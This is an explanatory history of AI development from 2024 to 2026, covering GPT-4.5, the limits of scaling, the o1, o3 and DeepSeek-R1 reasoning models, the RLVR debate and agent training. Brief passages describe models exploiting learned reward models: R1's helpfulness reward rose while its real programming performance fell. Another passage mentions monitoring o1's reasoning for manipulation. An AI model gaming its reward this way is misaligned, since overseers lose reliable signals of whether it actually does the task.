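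### From Meta to Chinese laboratories

Meta itself stopped releasing the weights of its best models. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and it never released the largest, Behemoth. A year later Meta brought out a much stronger model, Muse Spark, but offered it only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the 151.6 scored by Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model that month.

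Chinese companies had stronger reasons to publish their models' weights. Many foreign customers would hesitate to send their data to a server in China but can run a downloaded model themselves, and a company short of chips benefits when others run its models on their own computers. Publishing also let the laboratories build on one another's work. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's design, with relatively few changes. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier. OpenAI had released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that August, but it scored 140.8 on the index, five points below a Qwen model from July.

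The Chinese lead in open models may not last. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API. In October 2026, Brand and Lambert described a recovery among Western open models and new pressure from the Chinese and US governments in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. China's commerce ministry had proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. The US Department of Homeland Security had restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement.

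## The largest pretraining runs and GPT-4.5, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 many people expected the next large advance to come from a much bigger training run. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole GPT number, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The leaked estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute, which roughly fits this pattern. Another hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Many had expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

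No company had enough processors for a hundredfold increase in training compute, though a tenfold increase was possible. Finishing the hundredfold run in 95 days, about the time GPT-4 reportedly took, would have required more than 700,000 Nvidia H100s running at a third of their peak speed. xAI had what was probably the largest single cluster in late 2024, with about 100,000.

### Reports of shrinking returns

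In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Google's next Gemini had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic was having trouble with its largest Claude 3.5 model. Both articles relied on unnamed sources. Sam Altman responded on Twitter that "there is no wall".

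Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company in May 2024, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that December, he said that compute keeps growing because processors improve and companies build larger clusters, but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end.

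### The predicted data shortage

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI had published the best-known estimates behind this argument earlier in 2024. They put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure excludes very low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends.

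Under that rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, D = √(C/0.3):

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| 10 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 26 |
| 100 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 82 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 258 |

A model with ten times GPT-4's compute would therefore need less than a tenth of the estimated stock, and even the hoped-for GPT-5 would need under a third. The shortage would become severe at about a thousand times GPT-4's compute. These figures are rough, partly because the rule comes from dense models and frontier developers were moving to mixtures of experts.

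The shortage could matter earlier in practice. Developers have to find, clean and sometimes license the text, and Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had each used only about 15 trillion tokens. Developers also tend to use the best text first, so the next 10 trillion tokens will probably help less than the previous 10 trillion. But they can also gain by choosing text better, which a token count doesn't measure. In small training runs, Patel and Han found that the improvements in public datasets from 2019 to 2025 were equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute.

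### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model yet and attributed its gains to more compute and data and to changes in architecture and optimization. The announcement gave no figures for parameters or compute, but it said that every new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities, which suggests a tenfold increase in compute.

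OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released four weeks earlier. All scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
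| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and its largest lead over o3-mini was in factual knowledge. It answered 37.1% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. Right and wrong answers add up to almost 100% for both models, so GPT-4.5 made fewer errors almost entirely by answering more questions correctly, rather than by declining to answer.

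The much smaller o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and somewhat higher in science. In programming, o3-mini was better at fixing bugs, but GPT-4.5 completed about twice as much freelance work by value ($186,125 against $89,625). Testers modestly preferred GPT-4.5 to the much cheaper GPT-4o, choosing its answers 57 to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of request.

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o at the time. OpenAI wrote at the launch that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that the company might not keep offering the model to developers. In April it released the much cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API, which it did in July, less than five months after the launch. Some ChatGPT subscribers kept access for longer.

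### Grok 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth

xAI had introduced Grok 3 ten days before GPT-4.5 and said that it had used ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Without reasoning, Grok 3 scored 75.4% on GPQA and 52.2% on AIME 2024 by xAI's own account, better than GPT-4.5 on both. It did much worse on SimpleQA, at 43.6%. So xAI, a company less than two years old, had roughly caught up with OpenAI by building a very large cluster. It had not pulled far ahead, though, and it presented a reasoning version of Grok 3 at the same time.

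Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active, and Meta was training it on more than 30 trillion tokens. That comes to at least

6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests, but Epoch AI judged that it did not clearly outperform the best competing models. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Behemoth is weak evidence about the limits of scale, because its compute was only about two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. Meta's smaller Llama 4 models had disappointed developers too, which points to problems with Meta's training methods.

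### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

GPT-4.5 disappointed partly because it was too small a step. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, but a half step in the numbering corresponds to ten times the compute, while a full step corresponds to a hundred. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of the Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate the difference. Starting from GPT-4's estimated compute, with 20 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.028 and a hundred times lowers it by 0.047. By this measure, a half step brings about 60% of the improvement of a full step, so the smaller increase in compute explains only some of the disappointment.

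GPT-4.5 was also a larger improvement than its reception suggests. It scored 138 on Epoch AI's capability index, 12 points above GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 had scored only 7 points above GPT-3.5. Scale doesn't explain all of the gain, since OpenAI also had two years to improve its data and post-training. But by February 2025 people were mostly comparing GPT-4.5 with o1, which had scored 143, and with o3-mini, which cost far less to use.

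That comparison put GPT-4.5 at a disadvantage because OpenAI had not trained it to reason before answering, which is probably the main reason it looked weak in mathematics. On AIME it scored four times as high as GPT-4o, which also answered directly. OpenAI expected larger base models to be a better foundation for reasoning, but it did not release a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, which would have tested this.

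GPT-4.5's running cost is a better explanation for its withdrawal than for its scores. Few developers would pay 30 times GPT-4o's input price for somewhat better writing and more factual knowledge. High running costs also make reasoning training harder, because the model has to write many long solutions during training.

Whether GPT-4.5 lacked data is harder to judge because OpenAI has not said how much text it used. Twenty-six trillion tokens would have been a lot to collect in 2024. But if OpenAI had used far less, GPT-4.5's loss should have improved clearly less than the formula predicts.

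### GPT-5's smaller training run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less training compute than its predecessor. To explain the drop, Epoch AI says that until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so productive that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

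Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, then with the new methods the same $2 million of post-training could produce equal overall performance from a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, depends on the benchmark, and is unlikely to apply to factual recall, where o3-mini did badly.

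Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to spend the savings on far more post-training for a smaller model. Reasoning training requires high-quality tasks, which take a long time to design, and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in programming, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 for nearly two years. Epoch AI is less sure that running costs mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used its output to train one that was cheaper to run.

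The analysis relies on outside estimates, and OpenAI has not confirmed the reasons, but it fits what other companies did. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew fivefold a year. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its final training run was smaller.

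Epoch AI did not expect the pause in scaling to last. Developers were increasing post-training compute perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it in eight months, and any further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders could only guess how well these base models predicted text until November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, with a loss of roughly 0.88 against 0.90 on his chart. The Chinchilla formula gives a similar improvement, 0.028, for a tenfold increase in compute. The match may be partly luck, since the formula comes from much smaller models and ordinary text, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute GPT-4o used.

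OpenAI's main series of models hardly improved over the same period. There was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Across all the models from 2022 to early 2026, Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year, which means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year. (It fell much faster later in 2026.)

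The line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is probably flat because OpenAI did not base its main models on much larger pretraining runs. It does not prove that scaling had stopped working, since the model that OpenAI described as its largest did predict text better. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, OpenAI was held back by engineering problems, not by a limit on what larger models can learn.

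GPT-4.5's lower loss doesn't show whether the improvement was worth its price. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this without the company's compute figures.

The measurement itself is also uncertain, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, an equally good model would have a loss about 0.027 higher, enough to hide a gain the size of GPT-4.5's. This could make the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 look smaller than it was. It would not affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o if they share a tokenizer, as they appear to.

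OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely. OpenAI chose the measure before seeing the 2026 results. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company was already using loss on its private code to judge GPT-4.5, because public benchmarks had leaked into training data.

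Critics have also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and other text. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. But each set combined three sources, whereas OpenAI's record uses only one, and losses on individual sources were not always so strongly correlated.

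Even a perfect measure of pretraining loss would miss much of what changed between 2023 and 2025. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

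## Reasoning models from o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and o3, 2024 to 2025

Most of o3's lead over GPT-4o on the capability index probably came from training o3 to write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI released the first model of this kind in September 2024, but the idea was more than two years old.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and STaR

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer a word problem immediately, the whole calculation must fit into one pass through its layers. Writing the steps first gives it another pass for every token and lets it use the results it has already written.

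In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google got models to do this by spelling out the steps in the prompt's examples. If an example asked how many bottles are left after 5 break from four crates of 12, its answer would be "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 5 = 43" instead of just "43". PaLM scored 58% on the GSM8K word problems with such examples, but only about 18% without the steps. Small models gained little or nothing, because the steps they wrote were fluent but often illogical.

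Eric Zelikman and colleagues went further in *STaR* (2022) and trained a model on its own successful reasoning:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For questions the model got wrong, they reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

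The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J reached 72.5% on a common-sense test this way, against 60.0% when the researchers trained it to answer directly. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. But even with STaR, GPT-J solved only about 11% of the problems on GSM8K. STaR uses failed attempts only to prompt a second try, whereas reinforcement learning can make them less likely.

### o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. An early version, o1-preview, became available that day, and the full model followed in December. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the training problems, the algorithm or how it scored the answers.

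| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces contests, share of human competitors beaten | 11% | 62% | 89% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The AIME is a 15-problem exam for strong American high school students. GPT-4o typically solved one or two problems, and o1 solved eleven. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, o1 improved only slightly on GPT-4o.

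OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the compute. The charts did not show the absolute amounts of compute.

The second chart mattered because developers had lacked a good way to use more compute on a hard question. They could sample many answers and take a vote, but the table shows that this helped GPT-4o only a little. Separate attempts can't build on one another, while a model that keeps writing can notice an error and go back. Voting still helped o1, and its score rose to 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 of its answers.

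OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it did not train the model to follow its content policies in that text. OpenAI did not want to show users the unfiltered text, and it also cited competitive advantage, which presumably included stopping rivals from training on the reasoning.

The improvement was uneven. People preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that o1 got only modest scores on it and asked why they were so far below o1's results on other tests.

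### o3 on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with much better results on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles for about $20 each, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, which would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle at the same price per token. ARC Prize later thought the true figure might be closer to $30,000. It estimated that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

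OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it made comparisons with other models harder. François Chollet, who created the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough but noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI at medium effort, and less than 3% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

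The other striking result was on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Soon afterwards it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some contributing mathematicians had not known. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

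When Epoch AI tested the released o3, it solved about 10% of the problems. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, probably used less compute per problem and faced a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But 10% is a better guide to what customers got, and it was still a large advance.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1, and described its training in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which they applied reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without first showing it examples of good reasoning. They suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people rarely write down their checks and false starts.

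The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 16 per group.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it is than the rest of the group:

   A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

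4. Training changes the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. For each answer it maximises

   min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε so that one batch can't change the model too much. If ε were 0.2, a right answer would earn no further credit after becoming 20% more probable. As in RLHF, βD penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

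If two answers in a group of four are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If only one of the four were right, it would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four were right or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves some, but not all, of the time.

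The PPO algorithm used for InstructGPT usually needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is especially hard when the model may later reverse its reasoning. GRPO avoids the second network by using the group's average reward as the baseline. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed less compute and was easier to run.

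DeepSeek scored answers with simple rules, using a program to compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or to run the model's code against tests. A second reward encouraged the model to mark its reasoning and its answer separately. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were difficult to check automatically. It also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such a network's errors during long training runs.

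### R1-Zero's results

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and taking a majority vote among its answers raised the final score to 86.7%. Each step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. Its accuracy on the hardest of the MATH test's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward did not directly favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues highlight an "aha moment" in which the model stops partway through a solution to reconsider it.

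The training settings may have contributed to that moment. "Wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped. The base model's pretraining data also contained many worked solutions, including some that OpenAI's models had written and DeepSeek had picked up from the web. To check whether the results depended on earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so reinforcement learning worked without examples from o1.

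### The added stages of R1

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and added four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand R1-Zero solutions that people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a readable, conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for using one language throughout.
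3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that combined the rules for reasoning tasks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

All scores in this table are percentages. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge would prefer the model's answers to those of a reference model.

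| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The extra stages mainly made R1 more useful as an assistant. It was hardly better than R1-Zero on AIME and worse on GPQA. The last stage also confirmed DeepSeek's worry about learned reward models. When R1 trained for too long against the helpfulness model, its reward kept rising while its score on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used those rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

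R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for the December version of o1. On the 2025 exam, held after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so R1's performance was not just due to memorizing old problems.

Producing R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour. This was about 5% of V3's cost, calculated the same way. The figure excludes earlier experiments, and the low cost depended on having a strong base model. DeepSeek had earlier tried the method on two smaller models, but their answers grew longer and more repetitive, with no real gain on AIME.

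### Distillation into small models

Small models could still learn from R1's solutions. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, without reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score. On GPQA it scored 33.8%, far below GPT-4o's 49.9%, so it had gained a narrow skill rather than general ability.

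DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when trained to imitate R1. For a small model, imitating a stronger one gave better results with less compute, but the stronger model had to be trained first.

### Does RLVR create new abilities?

R1-Zero was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model can already do. They gave open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The RLVR models were clearly better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds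 of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images.

One of their experiments followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
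| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became more than twice as likely to solve a new problem on its first attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank. The shrinkage took time to appear. After the first 150 steps, the difference from the base model was less than a point, and three of the six algorithms tested did very slightly better than the base model on new problems.

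They also compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, another version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of 30 problems after RLVR, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. Models distilled from R1, however, beat their base model at every number of attempts, so they had apparently learned something it lacked.

A high pass@k shows that a model can produce a correct answer, but the model may have guessed it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit it at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Programming results showed the same pattern, and lucky guesses rarely pass programming tests, so luck can't explain the whole effect.

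Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. If training raises a model's success rate on each step from 30% to 90%, its chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 0.0006% to 35%. The base model would probably fail even with 1,024 attempts, although it could already do each step some of the time.

The replies mostly question how far the result generalises:

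- *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. The model then solved some problems that its starting model never solved in any number of attempts, especially of kinds the starting model was bad at.
- Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, an RLVR model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts. They relied on another language model to judge the reasoning.
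- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR can go beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum.

A small study of addition supports a position between the two sides. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared versions of one 7-billion-parameter model from before and after RLVR. Information about which digits to carry was about as easy to read from the model's internal activity before RLVR as after. But the later version wrote more useful steps, and when Dalton gave these to the earlier versions, they also answered more accurately. RLVR had apparently improved the steps the model wrote but not what it represented internally, at least for addition.

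Short RLVR runs on small models seem to do mostly what Yue and colleagues describe. But their longest run in the table was 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. They left open whether much more training would change the result, and the later studies suggest that it can.

### How the gains scale with compute

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of AIME scores for o1 and o3. Epoch AI concluded that the horizontal axis almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute, which was ten times higher for o3 than for o1. An early version of o1, trained with about a ten-thousandth as much as o3, scored around 25%. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, as it did during R1-Zero's training.

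In a systematic study using more than 400,000 processor-hours, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues instead fitted S-shaped curves, in which accuracy eventually levels off. Some changes to the training recipe raised this limit, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. The researchers could predict the result of a 100,000-processor-hour run from its early part. Their curves are compatible with the earlier straight-line trend, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis.

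Developers spent little on reinforcement learning at first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, though DeepSeek's later figures suggest it cost less than a third of that. Epoch AI expected growth in this spending to slow to about fourfold a year once reinforcement learning reached the scale of the largest training runs.

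The supply of training problems was another possible limit, besides compute. Yue and colleagues report that when a model kept training on the same 2,000 problems, its first-attempt score rose by 16 points on those problems between steps 150 and 450, but by only 3 on new ones. Developers therefore need a growing supply of varied problems with answers that a program can check.

### Faster progress, mainly where answers can be checked

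In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and checked how well each predicted later models. On three measures (its capability index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

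Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 index points a year and other models by 6. The two trend lines are about 4.7 points apart at o1-preview's release, so the one-off jump was equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. DeepSeek's R1 showed a similar jump, scoring 6.6 points higher than V3, which was built on the same base model and came out less than a month earlier.

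The faster trend is harder to attribute to reasoning training because developers increased reinforcement learning and the compute used for answering at about the same time. Epoch AI also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the later line includes gains from better pretraining, data and tools. Those gains may be why the index shows no slowdown up to mid-2026, although Epoch AI had expected progress might slow once reinforcement learning reached the scale of the largest training runs.

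A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which is based on a test called WeirdML. In WeirdML, models write machine learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers had been training for. However, the test had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Developers had concentrated on both, and in both a program can check an answer, as RLVR requires. For writing, DeepSeek had been unable to find a reward that held up under long training. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in work that has no clear right answer.

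## Agents and the return of pretraining gains, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on any task whose result a program can check, including tasks that take hundreds of steps. In 2025 developers increasingly used it to train agents. Programmers had tried to turn GPT-4 into an agent in 2023 by running it in a loop, but OpenAI had not trained it for such work, and it usually failed at longer tasks.

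### How developers train an agent

DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in December 2025, in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2. To train the model to fix software bugs, the company proceeded roughly as follows:

1. It collected bug reports from GitHub together with the fixes that people had written. For each one, a separate agent installed the project on an isolated virtual computer, the environment. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others.
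2. The model read the bug report and wrote a command, for example to open a file. The surrounding software ran the command and added the output to the model's context. The model then wrote its next command, and continued until it submitted a fix.
3. A program ran the tests and gave the whole attempt a reward.
4. DeepSeek compared several attempts at the same bug using GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, and made the model's choices in the better attempts more probable.

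Long attempts make this harder than training on mathematics problems. A single reward covers every command in an attempt, so a pointless command in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the one that found the bug. Training needs many attempts to distinguish the two. The model may also have changed by the time a slow attempt ends, so DeepSeek ignored failed attempts that the updated model had become unlikely to repeat.

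Most everyday tasks don't come with tests, so DeepSeek had an agent create tasks along with programs to check the answers. For a travel task, the agent filled a database with hotels and attractions, wrote tools for searching it, and then wrote a task, a solution and a checking program. A trip plan that must meet many constraints is much easier to check than to produce. The agent made each task gradually harder, and DeepSeek kept those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% and GPT-5 solved 62%. Training on the created tasks also raised scores on other tool-use benchmarks, which training on code and web search alone had not done.

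DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training V3.2 as on pretraining it. A year earlier, post-training had taken about 0.2% of V3's processor-hours.

### Limited context and many copies
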